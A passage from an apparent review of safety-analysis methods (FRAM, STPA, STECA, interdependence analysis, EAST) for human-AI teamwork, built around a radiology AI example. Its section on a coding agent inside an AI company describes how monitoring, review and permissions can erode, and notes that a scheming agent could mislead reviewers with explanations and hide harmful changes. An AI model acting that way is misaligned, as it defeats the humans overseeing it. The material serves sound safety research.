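The models of shared driving and the Collins contracts include some of these moves. HAVEit's automation could propose a change of control, and the driver could ignore the proposal or override the automation. In the Collins team's other scenario, a damaged vehicle on the landing pad forces the pilot to abort a landing, and the copilot suggests an alternative site and explains why. The pilot can accept the suggestion or ask for other options and choose one. The two exchange proposals, although the pilot makes the final choice.

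None of them includes an appeal. When the pilot rejects a sensor warning, the copilot can repeat it while the fault lasts, and the 2025 version can also show the size of the error. But the copilot cannot answer the pilot's objection, because the pilot replies only "disagree" without giving a reason. In the radiology case, by contrast, the radiologist said what was wrong with the measurement, so the system could drop its claim about growth and keep the one about the edge.

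A refusal can still have lasting effects. In the 2025 version, when the pilot rejects a warning about a moderate error, the copilot becomes less likely to give a similar warning again, whether the pilot rejected it because the sensor was fine or because there was no time to look. A radiology system that learned in this way could gradually stop raising objections that its users found inconvenient, and the record would show fewer disagreements over time.

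Engineers could add appeals to a contract model fairly easily. A case could be proposed, refused, under appeal or settled, with rules for moving between these states. A program could then check that every appeal ends before a deadline and that nobody places an order while an appeal is open. In the reading room, this would expose the danger that both parties consider a case undecided and wait for each other. But an analyst would have to think of adding appeals, because none of the procedures described here includes a step that prompts this.

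The program would check only the order of the moves, so it would accept both an appeal that the system won with good evidence and one that the radiologist abandoned because she was tired. The contracts also depend on both parties recognising each move when it happens, so the proof would not cover an ambiguous parting remark such as the radiologist's "three months, then".

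## Modelling joint work as linked functions

An analyst using control structures, lists of combined actions or contracts starts from the parties and asks what each may do. An analyst can also start from the work, by listing what has to happen for a patient to get a follow-up scan in time, and consider later who does it. The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), devised by the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel, takes this approach.

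Patriarca (2020) dates the first description of FRAM to 2004, when the last two letters stood for "Accident Model". Hollnagel now presents it as a way to describe how people do something, whether it goes well or badly. ICAO's *Safety Risk Management Methodologies (SRM)* (2024) explains it to aviation safety experts, and Fassam's *The investigator's toolkit* describes it as one of the methods England's health safety investigators use. Other researchers have applied it to an industrial robot.

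### Functions and their six aspects

Hollnagel (2018), in *The Functional Resonance Analysis Method*, names each function with a verb phrase, such as "to order the scan". The name leaves open how the function happens and who performs it. An analyst can note the performer in a free-text description, but the diagram has no symbol for one. A function has up to six aspects:

- *Input* is what the function transforms, or the signal that starts it.
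- *Output* is the result.
- *Precondition* is something that must be true before the function can begin, although it does not start the function.
- *Resource* is something the function needs or uses up while it runs.
- *Control* is whatever guides the function, such as a procedure, a plan or the expectations of colleagues.
- *Time* covers deadlines, durations and the order of functions.

The radiology case needs at least five functions. The table includes a column for the performers, although a FRAM diagram would not.

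| Function | Performer | Input | Output | Other aspects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To flag suspicious spots | AI system | New scan | Flag with reasons | |
| To agree on follow-up | Radiologist and AI system | Flag with reasons | Agreed interval | Resource: earlier scan. Time: end of shift |
| To order the scan | Radiologist by day, AI system at night | Agreed interval | Order | Control: night rule |
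| To book the appointment | Booking clerk | Order | Appointment | Resource: free scanner slots. Control: booking rule |
| To set the rules | Hospital | | Night rule, booking rule | |

Two functions become linked, or coupled, when the Output of one has the same name as an aspect of another, so the analyst does not draw the links. *How to Build a FRAM Model* gives the rule that aspects must not "appear out of nowhere" or "disappear into nowhere". The table breaks this rule because no function produces the scans or the free slots, and none uses the appointment. The analyst therefore has to add the function "to scan the patient", which turns appointments into scans and uses up slots. This addition shows that follow-up patients compete with everyone else for the same scanner. An analyst who began with the radiologist and the AI system might have left out the scanner's timetable.

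To keep a model from growing indefinitely, Hollnagel separates foreground functions, whose variation the analyst studies, from background functions, which the analyst assumes stay constant. "To set the rules" is a background function because the hospital will not rewrite its rules while a patient waits. The couplings show only which functions could affect which others. To study a particular scenario, the analyst works out which couplings are active in it. Hollnagel calls the result an instantiation of the model.

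### Work as imagined and work as done

A procedure describes *work as imagined*, the job as its designers or managers think it happens. *Work as done* is what people actually do. The two differ because no procedure covers every condition and people adjust to the time, information and equipment they have. Clay-Williams, Hounsgaard and Hollnagel (2015), in *Where the rubber meets the road*, point out that most of these adjustments turn out well and look correct afterwards, while the few that turn out badly get called errors.

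FRAM is mainly for modelling work as done, so analysts have to talk to the people who do the work, and preferably watch them. Hollnagel suggests asking how they know they can begin, what they do when information is missing, and what they normally take for granted. For *Unwritten rules of healthcare assistance for robotic systems*, researchers who wanted to design a robotic assistant built a FRAM model from 28 observations of wound care after surgery. They chose the method because engineers often design for work as imagined.

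Suppose the radiology department's booking rule lets the clerk schedule a scan up to four weeks after the date on the order. An interview then reveals that when a spot worries the radiologist, she signs the order and also phones the clerk to ask for a slot on the exact date on the order, a step that is in no procedure. In the FRAM model, "to order the scan" now has a second Output, the phone call, which is a Control on "to book the appointment".

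At night the AI system performs the same function by following the written procedure, so it does not make the phone call that the radiologist makes during the day. An analyst can see the missing coupling by comparing the daytime and night-time instantiations. The hospital gave the AI system the work as the hospital imagined it, which omitted this part of what the radiologist did.

### How ordinary variation combines

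For each foreground function, the analyst describes how the Output can vary. It may come too early, on time, too late or not at all, and it may be precise, acceptable or imprecise. The performer, working conditions or upstream functions can cause this variation. Hollnagel's central idea is that variations too small to count as failures can reinforce one another, much as small pushes at the right frequency make a structure swing. He calls this functional resonance. Variations can also cancel out, as when a careful colleague makes up for a vague instruction.

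Suppose the department reopens after a public holiday with twice the usual number of scans. The AI system flags more spots than usual, and each flag is reasonable. The radiologist has many cases to work through, so she and the system do not settle on a three-month follow-up for one patient until the last minutes of her shift. She goes home, and the system places the order that night. The clerk receives it without a phone call. The busy day has produced many other follow-up orders, so the scanner is nearly full at three months, and the clerk books the patient's scan for four months out. The spot is a fast-growing cancer, and it spreads in the fourth month.

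Everyone kept to the rules. The system was allowed to order, the clerk was allowed to book a month late, and no rule required the radiologist to phone. Each variation would also have been harmless alone. In a quiet week, the clerk would still have booked the night order for the right date. Even with a full timetable, the clerk would probably have found a slot if the radiologist had phoned.

The two problems coincided because the rush of scans caused both. It pushed the order into the night, so the phone call did not happen, and it filled the timetable, which made the call necessary. This informal safeguard therefore tends to be missing on the days when patients most need it. An analyst who looked at the order and the booking separately would find both acceptable.

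### Searching forwards from work or backwards from hazards

In *Safety III*, Leveson (2020) doubts that anyone can describe all the expected variation in a nontrivial job. She is criticising Safety-II, Hollnagel's wider programme of studying how things go right. She has investigated accidents in which the operators' behaviour made sense afterwards but would have been very hard to predict. She says hazard analysts work backwards from hazards because nobody can check every way of operating a complex system to see whether it leads to one.

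The radiology model supports her point. An Output can arrive with any of three timings and any of three degrees of precision, or not arrive at all, which makes ten possibilities. With four foreground functions, there are already 10,000 (10⁴) combinations. Hollnagel suggests looking first at functions with many couplings, which is sensible but leaves much to the analyst's judgement. His method has no equivalent of the lists in STPA-Teaming.

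Leveson also argues that people can learn the wrong lesson from success. If her husband always fills the car's tank, she learns not to check it, and the one time he forgets, she is stranded. But FRAM is useful in cases like hers. In a model of how the couple use the car, a full tank would be the Output of "to fill the tank" and a Precondition of "to drive", so the analyst would see that she relied on a habit he had never promised to keep.

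An STPA analyst who started from "the patient goes without timely follow-up" would probably ask why the clerk booked late and find that the timetable was full. They would learn of the phone call only by asking the staff how booking works. Analysts can ask this when using STPA, but a FRAM analysis normally begins with such questions.

The two camps also disagree about what to do with the answer. Surfing Complexity's *Safe by design?* (2020) sums up Leveson's view as holding that a system that depends on people adapting is already dangerous, whereas resilience engineers think such dependence is inevitable. Both views are useful in the radiology department. The hospital first has to discover the phone call, and can then add a latest acceptable date to every order, which protects patients no matter who places the order.

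### A coding agent inside an AI company

In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) applied FRAM to an AI agent that writes and runs code inside the company that develops it. They examined the risk of loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably limit, audit, reverse or halt the AI's changes in time to prevent serious harm. They also analysed the same scenario with STPA and with STECA (System-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis), a related method for systems that exist only as concepts.

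The company is a generic one. Carlucci and colleagues reconstructed it from AI developers' published safety frameworks and risk reports, from legislation and from research. They assumed that it has reasonable safeguards, including automated monitoring, restrictions on what the agent can run, and human review before its code joins the company's shared codebase. Their FRAM model has six functions:

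- *To develop software using an AI agent.* A developer sets the task, approves some of the agent's steps and submits the result for review.
- *To generate and execute code changes.* The agent writes and runs code, and explains what it has changed.
- *To integrate changes into the codebase.* Automated tests, an AI reviewer and a human reviewer check the change before it goes live.
- *To monitor and oversee agent activity.* Automated monitors and human analysts examine sessions after they end and produce a risk score.
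- *To provide development infrastructure and compute.* This is a background function.
- *To set and maintain policies, permissions and constraints.* This is also in the background, though every foreground function depends on it.

Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that they modelled work as imagined, since they worked from documents. Their model could not include anything like the radiologist's phone call. Only someone who watched the company's reviewers would know whether they have an unwritten habit that catches bad code, or one that lets it through.

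They also had to override one of FRAM's defaults, Hollnagel's assumption that machines vary little while people vary often and widely. The coding agent varies about as much as a person, but works at the speed and scale of a machine and without a person's social accountability. Hollnagel allows exceptions when there is reason to expect variation, so the change was small. But an analyst who kept the default would treat the agent as the steadiest part of the system and ask mostly about the people around it.

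### Four ways for safeguards to weaken

From the couplings, Carlucci and colleagues derived four patterns in which control could erode although no single part fails.

The first pattern is correlated drift. Staff grant exceptions to permissions, retire monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and leave review requirements unchanged while the agent produces more and more code. Each decision is reasonable, but the same pressures drive them all, and they all weaken the safeguards. Describing this pattern required focusing on the policy function, because an analysis that assumed constant policies would have missed it.

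A model can also be replaced overnight while the monitors remain tuned to the old one. This is a danger, but it is an odd example of resonance because it starts with one abrupt change rather than several small variations.

The third pattern is a slow feedback loop. The agent's code, tests and documentation enter the codebase, which the agent then reads as background for its next task. Over months, the company's idea of normal code comes to reflect the agent's judgement. If the agent has a systematic bias, the tests that should catch it may share that bias.

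In the last pattern, the human reviewer receives the agent's explanation together with its code. Carlucci and colleagues argue that the explanation sets the reviewer's expectations, so the reviewer confirms that the code does what the agent says instead of working out what it does. They stress that this affects even careful reviewers and is not caused by lack of time.

Suppose the agent removes a permission check and explains that an earlier check makes it redundant. The reviewer finds the earlier check and approves the change. But a request can reach the same code by another route that skips the earlier check. The agent may sincerely believe its explanation, but that explanation leads the reviewer to look only for the earlier check and not for other routes.

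This danger differs from that of a bad argument in a conversation, because the reviewer in this model does not question the agent, so the two do not deliberate together. If the reviewer would have approved any change with a plausible explanation, the verdict is not really a joint judgement either, because removing the reviewer's assessment would not alter the result. The company may then have little more than one assessment when it believes it has two. The radiologist was in a stronger position because she had judged the spot benign before the system gave its reasons.

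Other sources of information may not help the reviewer much. The researchers count four independent sources that feed into the integration decision: the developer, the agent, the company's policies and the monitors. However, the agent's explanation reaches the reviewer through the developer, who has probably read it too. Monitoring takes place after the session, so the risk score may arrive after the code has gone live.

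Carlucci and colleagues did not measure how strongly explanations sway reviewers, which would require experiments on AI advice. Their diagram also does little to reveal this influence, because it treats the code and its explanation as one Output that reaches the reviewer as a submitted change. An analyst could make the danger more visible by listing the code as the reviewer's Input and the explanation as a Control, since the explanation guides how the reviewer reads the code. FRAM can therefore represent an explanation's influence on a judgement, but the analyst has to notice that influence before choosing the aspect.

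FRAM also assumes that variation comes from people and systems doing their best. Carlucci and colleagues point out that the method doesn't cover an agent that writes a misleading explanation on purpose. None of their four patterns requires a scheming agent, but such an agent could exploit the last one, and would presumably put its worst changes where reviewers trust it most. A model that includes only honest mistakes would then understate the risk.

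### How the STPA findings compare

For STPA, Carlucci and colleagues drew a control structure with the codebase as the process at the bottom and three controllers above it: a safety and security oversight team, a software engineer and the agent itself. They identified eight hazards, including safeguards that do not match the agent's abilities and an agent that acts too fast for its overseers to notice and intervene.

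The unsafe control action that the analysis discusses most is the oversight team shutting the agent down too late, after it has produced something harmful. In one loss scenario, the team sees the problem but has to wait for the organisation's decision procedure. In another, the warning gets stuck in a queue. OpenAI, one of the companies whose documents the analysis used, reports a delay of about 30 minutes before a session is reviewed, during which an agent can do a great deal.

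Carlucci and colleagues conclude that STPA finds ways in which a control structure can fail, while FRAM finds ways in which a well-designed one can degrade through ordinary use. This fairly describes what the two methods encourage, but their findings overlap more than it suggests. In one STPA hazard, the agent influences the tests and criteria used to evaluate it, and the FRAM loop through the codebase shows how this could happen. The STPA scenarios also include staff who gradually stop reacting to warnings after many false alarms, which is close to correlated drift.

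The misled reviewer may be missing from the main STPA findings partly because of how the researchers drew the system. Their seven control actions include stopping the agent, changing its permissions and writing code, but not approving a change. If they had added "approve the change", step three would have produced the unsafe action of approving code with a security flaw. Their list of causes already included excessive trust and misleading feedback, so they might well have then identified the misled reviewer.

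The study cannot settle which method finds more, because the same team performed all the analyses in parallel and had help from language models. For STPA, one language model generated about 250 loss scenarios and a second instance grouped them into general types. For FRAM, a language model helped to identify couplings and suggested candidate patterns. The researchers checked the results and warn that this help may have skewed which scenarios they considered. They also expect that other analysts would draw different models from the same documents. They dropped two early FRAM patterns, one because the assumed safeguards made it unrealistic and one because it was only ordinary software quality management. This suggests good judgement, but it doesn't replace a comparison by separate teams.

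### Published actions without an owner

STECA produced the study's most concrete finding. Carlucci and colleagues combined the public documents into one description of how a generic company governs its internal AI. They then listed each control action in a table, with columns for the controller, the process it controls and the feedback it receives. Four actions had nobody in the controller column:

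- keeping the rules on the AI's access to sensitive resources up to date
- assessing catastrophic risk from internal use and writing quarterly summaries of it
- pausing or restricting the AI, or rerouting its work, when confidence in it falls
- reporting safety incidents to the regulator.

California's SB 53 requires the risk summaries and the incident reports, so outsiders have a particular reason to ask who is responsible for them. The companies may well have assigned all four actions internally. Carlucci and colleagues note that the finding concerns only the public record.

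They also report that a named executive can expand an AI's deployment before a full audit, but that nobody has the matching power to contract it. This claim is weakened because, according to their own table, the same executive can also restrict deployment as part of decisions about scaling. A narrower but still serious gap remains in the public documents, which do not establish who may pause a model already in use when people begin to doubt it.

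### Who must act

The STECA table exposed the missing owners because it has a column for them. A FRAM model has no such column, so it can pass every completeness check even if nobody performs one of its functions. The software flags an Output that goes nowhere, but it does not flag "to order the scan" when the radiologist and the AI system each leave it to the other. FRAM prompts the analyst to consider an order that never comes, because "not at all" is one of the ways an Output can vary, but it does not prompt them to ask who should have placed the order.

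In a paper in Macedo and Pierce's *Proceedings of the 20th International Overture Workshop* (2022), Oda and colleagues modelled a small example, a software team in which a reviewer checks every piece of new code. They then added an automated style checker. The quality team now reads the checker's reports and requests a review only when the code looks suspicious. The FRAM diagram represents this request as a Precondition of the review, which shows that adding the checker changed when people look at code. The diagram does not show who must notice when a necessary request has not been made. Oda and colleagues acknowledge that it does not give a detailed control structure.

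Leaving out the controller also lets FRAM represent a joint verdict, which had no place in a control structure. In FRAM, "to agree on follow-up" is a single function with two performers, and its Output is the joint verdict. The analyst can ask how the verdict varies and what it affects without first attributing it to either performer.

The quality of the verdict is harder to capture. Hollnagel counts an Output as precise if it meets the needs of the functions downstream. The clerk needs only an interval, so "three months" is usable even if the radiologist misremembered the slice thickness and the system accepted her mistake. Hollnagel also counts incorrect Outputs as imprecise, so an analyst who knows about the error can record it. To examine the conversation itself, the analyst can split the function into smaller ones, including "to check an objection", and list the earlier scan as a Resource,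 which shows the reader that the system cannot check the objection without it. However, the procedure does not require the analyst to include this check.

The ownership problem is easier to fix. Carlucci and colleagues wrote the performer in brackets after the name of each function. But one of their functions combines automated checks, an AI reviewer and a human reviewer, and the diagram does not show who decides if they disagree. Hollnagel says analysts may add aspects to the original six, so they could add one for the performer and, as in STECA, treat a blank as a finding. Other researchers have combined FRAM with interdependence analysis, which tabulates how each agent can perform or support each task.

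An analyst can also model the allocation of authority as a separate function, "to assign the case", whose Output is a Precondition of "to order the scan". The analyst can then ask the usual questions about how the assignment might vary. It may come too late, after both parties have ordered, or not at all. It may also be imprecise, like the radiologist's parting remark, "three months, then". FRAM therefore handles negotiated authority better than its lack of controllers would suggest, but only if the analyst remembers to include the assignment as a function.

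## Mapping how people and machines depend on each other

A FRAM model of the reading room lists what has to happen for the patient but not who should do it. The oldest way to assign each function is to ask whether a person or a machine would do it better. Many researchers think this comparison leaves out most of what matters when the two work together, and some have developed ways to map how each depends on the other.

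### Dividing tasks between person and machine

In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report for the US National Research Council on the future of air traffic control. It named six things that people did better than machines at the time, including detecting faint sights and sounds, recognising patterns and exercising judgement, and five that machines did better, including responding quickly and repeating routine tasks. These eleven statements are now known as the Fitts list. Designers who took the list literally would automate whatever machines do better and leave the rest to people.

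Levels of automation replace this either-or choice with a scale. *Teaming with industrial cobots*, in which Adriaensen, Costantino and colleagues also compare three safety methods on an industrial robot, traces the idea to a 1978 report by Sheridan and Verplank on remotely controlled undersea work. *Human-Centered Human-AI Collaboration (HCHAC)* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the ten levels, which run from level 1, where the computer offers no help, to level 10, where it decides everything and ignores the human.

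By day, the radiology system is at about level 5, where the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At night it moves up to level 7 if it must report its orders to the radiologist, or to level 8 if it reports them only when she asks. The scale is useful here because it shows that the night rule, as described, does not specify whether the system must report its orders, which she has to check in the morning. But the daytime system is rated level 5 whether she argues with it for ten minutes or approves its suggestion unread. Later versions of the scale rate information gathering, analysis, decision and action separately, but they would not record the argument either.

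Critics say that both approaches treat people and machines as substitutes. Dekker and Woods argue that neither people nor machines have fixed strengths and weaknesses, because giving a task to a computer changes what people are good at. If the AI system takes over measuring spots, for example, the radiologist gets less practice and may become worse at noticing a bad measurement. In *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (2011), Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues call levels of autonomy incomplete and insufficient for designing complex teams, because they take too little account of how team members depend on one another.

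De Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, defend the list as a theory of what designers automate, not a procedure for designers. The list is simple, covers both physical and mental work, and roughly matches what has happened in aviation, robotics and driving, where machines mostly collect data and handle routine control while people diagnose and plan. De Winter and Dodou add that theories about how people and machines complement each other don't determine whether a particular function should be automated, and are hard to test. The 1951 report also anticipated some of the later criticism, warning that pilots who relied on the autopilot might lose their skill and urging caution about expecting people to take over from a failed machine.

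The critics do need to tell designers who should order the scan. But the list's match with existing systems is weaker support for it than it looks. Designers may have made their choices partly because they had learned the list, and the match doesn't show whether those choices were safe. Some entries are also outdated, such as the one that people are better than machines at recognising visual patterns, which is what the radiology system is for. De Winter and Dodou accept that not all eleven statements still hold, and Fitts himself later called the list trivial and somewhat misleading.

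### The pair as one system

Erik Hollnagel and David Woods treat people and machines as a joint cognitive system, a single unit that perceives, decides and acts. Adriaensen, Pintelon and colleagues (2023) explain in *Systems-theoretic interdependence analysis in robot-assisted warehouse management* that such a unit can have properties that neither member has, because those properties depend on how the members represent, combine and pass on information.

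Suppose a hospital's scans include 100 cancers. The radiologist alone would miss ten of them, and the AI system alone would miss ten others. If the final decision always follows whichever one detected the cancer, together they miss none. If it always follows the one that missed it, they miss twenty, more than either would miss alone. An analyst cannot tell from the two individual error rates which will happen.

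Real human-AI pairs often do less well than their designers hope. Gao and colleagues cite a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and others in which people working with AI did not, on average, outperform the better of the two working alone. The pairs did beat both when creating content, but the gains were smaller when making decisions.

Xu and Gao (2024), in *Applying HCAI in Developing Effective Human-AI Teaming*, extend the theory to AI. They describe the AI system as a second cognitive agent that, like the human, perceives a situation, interprets it and predicts what will happen next. The two agents share goals, awareness of the situation, trust, decisions and control. Because the two agents have the same basic structure, a hazard analyst can ask what the radiologist noticed, how she interpreted it and what she expected, and then ask the same questions about the system.

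Xu and Gao make an exception to this symmetry for authority, insisting that humans lead the team and have the final say. This is partly a reply to critics such as Ben Shneiderman, who fear that calling an AI system a teammate will lead people to give up control. In *Human-Centered Human-AI Interaction (HC-HAII)*, Xu (2025) also says that people should keep the authority to decide even when they share tasks and trust with an AI system.

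This principle guides designers but does not settle the difficult cases. At night, the radiologist can exercise her final authority only by cancelling the order the next morning. During the day, she formally keeps that authority by signing, even if she signs whatever the system proposes. Xu and Gao say their framework still needs to be explored and validated in different fields, and it has no procedure for finding such gaps between formal and actual authority.

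### Common ground

The theory of joint activity is more specific about what the parties need from each other. In *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity*, Klein, Feltovich and colleagues (2004) generalise the psycholinguist Herbert Clark's work on how people use language together. They argue that people can coordinate only if they can predict one another, and that this depends on common ground, meaning the relevant knowledge, beliefs and assumptions they share. The parties also need a basic compact, an often unspoken agreement to help coordination. Under it, they align their goals to some degree, and each does a fair share of maintaining and repairing common ground.

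Clark specifies in *Common ground* that when people act jointly, they rely on the information they *think* they share. The radiologist who agreed to a follow-up scan did this by assuming that it would use thin slices, but the system did not have that information.

People try to guard against such mistakes by checking, as they talk, that each has understood what the other said. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in communication*, call this grounding. If the system had answered the radiologist's "three months, then" with "I'll place the order tonight", she could have confirmed or corrected it before she left. Grounding is harder at night, when a message from the system may get no answer until morning.

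Klein, Woods and others also drew up ten challenges for making automation a "team player". These include mutual predictability, negotiating goals, and directability, which means that one team member can change what another does. An AI system has not agreed to any compact, so designers have to work out which of these abilities it needs and build them in.

### Interdependence analysis step by step

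Matthew Johnson, a researcher at the Institute for Human and Machine Cognition in Florida, led the work that turned these ideas into a design method. (He is not one of the two Johnsons who worked on STPA.) In *Coactive Design*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014) complain that models of teamwork tend to list virtues, such as clear roles and effective communication, that engineers cannot build from. Their method, coactive design, starts from how people and machines depend on each other and uses this to derive requirements for the machine and its interface.

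They distinguish two kinds of interdependence. It is *hard* when one party cannot do the task without the other, as when a robot needs help to lift a heavy object. It is *soft* when help is optional but makes the work faster or more reliable, as when someone says "watch your step". In their experience, good teams differ from great ones mainly in how they handle soft interdependence. An ordinary list of who does what omits soft interdependence, because it records only who is assigned each task and not who could help.

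The analysis itself is a table. The designer breaks the work into tasks and lists the capacities that each task needs, such as knowledge, skills, information or time. The designer then considers each party in turn as the performer of the task, with the other in support, and rates them both:

- The performer may be able to do the task reliably, able but unreliable, only partly able, or unable.
- The supporter's help may be required, may make the result more reliable, may save time, or may be impossible.

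Here are three rows for the radiology case, assuming that the system receives the images without a record of their slice thickness and that nobody can reach the radiologist at night.

| Task | Capacity needed | AI system as performer | Radiologist as supporter | Radiologist as performer | AI system as supporter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measure the spot's growth | Both scans and their slice thickness | Partly able | Help required | Able | Saves time |
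| Choose the follow-up | Weighing the risk of waiting against the risk of a biopsy | Unreliable | Improves reliability | Unreliable | Improves reliability |
| Order the scan at night | Access to the order form | Able | Cannot help | Unable | Cannot help |

The designer next chooses which of these relationships to support, and works out what each requires. There are three kinds of requirement:

- *Observability*: each party can see what it needs to know about the other, the task and the surroundings.
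- *Predictability*: each can rely on what the other will do when planning its own actions.
- *Directability*: each can influence what the other does, through commands, suggestions or warnings.

Johnson and colleagues illustrate this step with a robot that can steer around obstacles but cannot always tell whether it could drive through one. For a person to help, they have to see the obstacle, their answer has to change the robot's route, and the robot has to ask reliably before it drives on. The robot's designer met these requirements with a handheld screen showing a picture and a yes-or-no question. If nobody answered in time, the robot decided for itself, much as the radiology system does after hours.

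### What the three rows reveal

The growth measurement has a hard dependency because the system needs the slice thickness and does not have it. The designer could have the radiologist type it in or have the system read it from the scanner's file. Either would meet the observability requirement, but only reading the file would protect the patient if the radiologist misremembers the thickness. The table therefore shows the designer what information was missing when the system accepted a false objection, but the designer still has to notice that a person's memory is a poor source for that information.

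Solving one dependency can also create another. In an example from Johnson and colleagues, a guide dog meets a blind person's need for navigation, but the person then needs a way to tell the dog where to go. Similarly, if the radiologist supplies the slice thickness, the system needs a way to check it.

Both parties are unreliable at choosing the follow-up, and each can improve on the other's choice. The system's question about what supported a scar fitted poorly into a control structure, but it counts as directability in coactive design, because directability runs in both directions and includes information offered to change another's behaviour.

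However, directability is a poor guide to whether the change was a good one, because a system that drops any claim a doctor disputes is highly directable. Johnson and colleagues say that designers should aim for enough observability, predictability and directability, not as much as possible. But how much is enough depends on which objections should succeed, which the table doesn't record. The table also requires the designer to name one performer in each arrangement, so it shows a verdict that the doctor and the system reach together as one party's work with the other's help.

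If the system fails to place the night order, nobody can help it, and it cannot help the radiologist place the order herself. Johnson and colleagues treat such a row as a critical path, where the performer has to be dependable because there is no alternative. The hospital could test the ordering software more thoroughly or add an on-call doctor, which would add another pair of columns to the table.

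### A humanoid robot and a hose

Johnson and colleagues tried the method in a 2013 competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. Each team remotely operated a simulated humanoid robot that had to cross rough ground, drive a vehicle, and attach a hose to a spigot. Johnson's team came first of the 26 teams that qualified, with 52 of a possible 60 points, and the runners-up had 39.

The most useful episode for safety came when the team automated part of the hose task. They recorded a successful sequence of movements for grasping and lifting the hose, and had the robot replay it. The replay kept failing because the robot could not detect whether it had gripped the hose, and the operator no longer had a chance to look. The team then let the operator step through the movements, but a bad grip still meant starting again. Finally, they let the operator pause, correct, repeat or skip each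 step. In the competition, 8 of 50 such sequences failed, and the team recovered every time.

The interdependence table showed the danger by recording that the robot could not verify its own grip. The hospital's night rule creates a similar danger, because the order goes out automatically, before the radiologist can look at it.

The victory is better evidence of the team's ability than of the method's value, because the competitors differed in many other ways. Johnson and colleagues admit that a creative designer could have invented the same features without the table. An operator can also see a poor grip quickly and try again, whereas a wrong follow-up chosen by the radiologist and the system may go unnoticed for months.

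### A robot on the stairs

Adriaensen and colleagues applied interdependence analysis to a working warehouse, where mobile robots travel between shelves and wait for workers to load each item. They wanted to know whether the analysis would add anything to a FRAM model. One researcher took a 90-minute training session, and the team interviewed six operators and five supervisors or managers. They then watched robot-assisted work for six hours and traditional work for two, and checked their models in further interviews with managers.

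The procedure has five steps. The analysts build a FRAM model from documents, then revise the part that interests them to match how people actually work. They add functions the staff want but do not have. They assign an agent to each function and, for each link between functions, rate whether the agent on one side needs help and whether the other can give it. Finally, they label each link where necessary help is missing as a problem of observability, predictability or directability.

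For example, workers looking for a robot that is ready for loading need to see the green light on it, which is a hard dependency. A display on the previous robot, a map on a monitor and two kinds of instruction from supervisors can also direct them to it. These soft dependencies make the work more efficient and give workers other ways to find a robot they cannot see.

The other example is an accident. Staff had rearranged the shelves without updating the QR codes that robots use to locate themselves. A robot that had lost its position was reset with one of these codes, so its map was wrong. It headed for a staircase whose door was open to improve ventilation during the Covid-19 pandemic. Its laser sensor could detect obstacles but not a drop in the floor, and the robot drove off the stairs while nobody was nearby.

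The FRAM model connected the shelves, the codes, the open door and the sensor, which different people would normally have handled separately. Interdependence analysis then drew attention to the reset. A worker performs the reset by holding the robot's reader up to a code, but people cannot read QR codes, so the worker could not see that this one gave the wrong location. Adriaensen and colleagues call this a lack of observability. A plain-text label next to the code would be a cheap fix, since a worker standing in aisle 7 would notice a label marked "aisle 4".

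The study shows that the combination can explain an accident and suggest a repair, but not that analysts would have found the problem beforehand, because the researchers chose the case after the robot had fallen. None of the people they interviewed could recall a robot hitting a person or an obstacle, and all trusted the robots to keep a safe distance. Adriaensen and colleagues also warn that analysing a whole warehouse in such detail would take several analysts and a lot of time.

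### From missing support to hazards

Interdependence analysis starts from tasks and capacities, whereas STPA starts from losses and hazards, and this affects which repairs analysts propose. Someone using STPA on the warehouse might start from the hazard that a robot comes too close to an unprotected drop, and derive the constraint that it must stay away from stairs even when its map is wrong. They would then propose a drop sensor or a barrier, because the readable label removes only one way the map can be wrong. Adriaensen and colleagues say the accident did not come from inadequate robot design, but an analyst who started from the drop would probably disagree.

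The ratings also don't show how much a gap matters. "Unreliable" could describe a system that misjudges the size of a spot by a millimetre or one that misses a cancer. Johnson and colleagues leave such questions to ordinary performance tests and human factors studies once the design is acceptable in other respects.

An analyst can still get from the table to a safety constraint by asking what would happen if the help were missing, late or wrong. The table shows the dependencies, but the analyst must supply this question and the hazards. Suppose the radiologist gives the wrong slice thickness, and the system then drops a correct claim about growth. A patient with a suspicious spot goes without timely follow-up, which is one of the hazards in the STPA analysis. The constraint is that the system must not drop the claim until it has checked the thickness in the scanner's file.

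Johnson and colleagues include permissions and prohibitions among the reasons parties depend on each other, but their ratings cover only what each party is capable of. The system therefore gets the same rating at night for a reserved case as for any other. An analyst would also have to record separately who is allowed to order and who can change that permission.

The most serious omission for joint decisions is a rating for support that makes the performer worse. The supporter's ratings run only from help that is impossible to help that is required. The coding agent's explanation could lead a careful reviewer to approve bad code, and a confident radiologist could lead the system to drop a correct finding, but the table would show both as support that improves reliability. Adding a fifth rating, for help that may mislead, would at least make the analyst consider when a party would do better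 alone.

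## Networks of tasks, agents and information

Interdependence analysis covers one task at a time. It shows that the AI system needs the slice thickness to measure a spot, but does not trace this information from the scanner to the appointment book. Event Analysis of Systemic Teamwork (EAST), which the ergonomics researcher Neville Stanton and colleagues first proposed in 2005, traces information through a whole system.

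### Awareness spread over people and devices

Situation awareness means knowing what is going on, what it means and what is likely to happen next. *Distributed situational awareness (DSA) in sociotechnical systems (STS)* (Stanton, 2023) links EAST to the idea that this awareness is spread over the people and devices in a system, rather than held in one person's head.

In the radiology case, the scanner's file contains the slice thickness, the radiologist has read about an old infection in the patient's notes, and the AI system has an exact measurement of the spot. None of them has all three pieces of information, but this can work well if each piece reaches whoever needs it in time. So an analyst asks where the slice thickness was recorded and whether it could reach the agent measuring the spot, rather than whether the radiologist was paying attention.

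Stanton and Harvey, in *Beyond human error taxonomies in assessment of risk in sociotechnical systems*, apply the same thinking to accidents, which they treat as failures to pass on information. They want this approach to replace lists of human errors. One of their examples is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which left harbour in 1987 and capsized because the crew on the bridge had no information that the bow doors were open.

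The idea fits that accident better than some joint decisions. The people on the bridge needed one fact, and anyone who had it would have known what to do. But the radiologist and the system could have every relevant fact between them and still give too much weight to the spot's edge.

### Building the networks

A full EAST study begins with observation and with interviews about critical decisions. In a shorter version, the analyst draws three networks directly from whatever data are available:

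- The *task network* links the activities that make up the work.
- The *social network* links the agents, which can be people, machines or organisations.
- The *information network* links related pieces of information.

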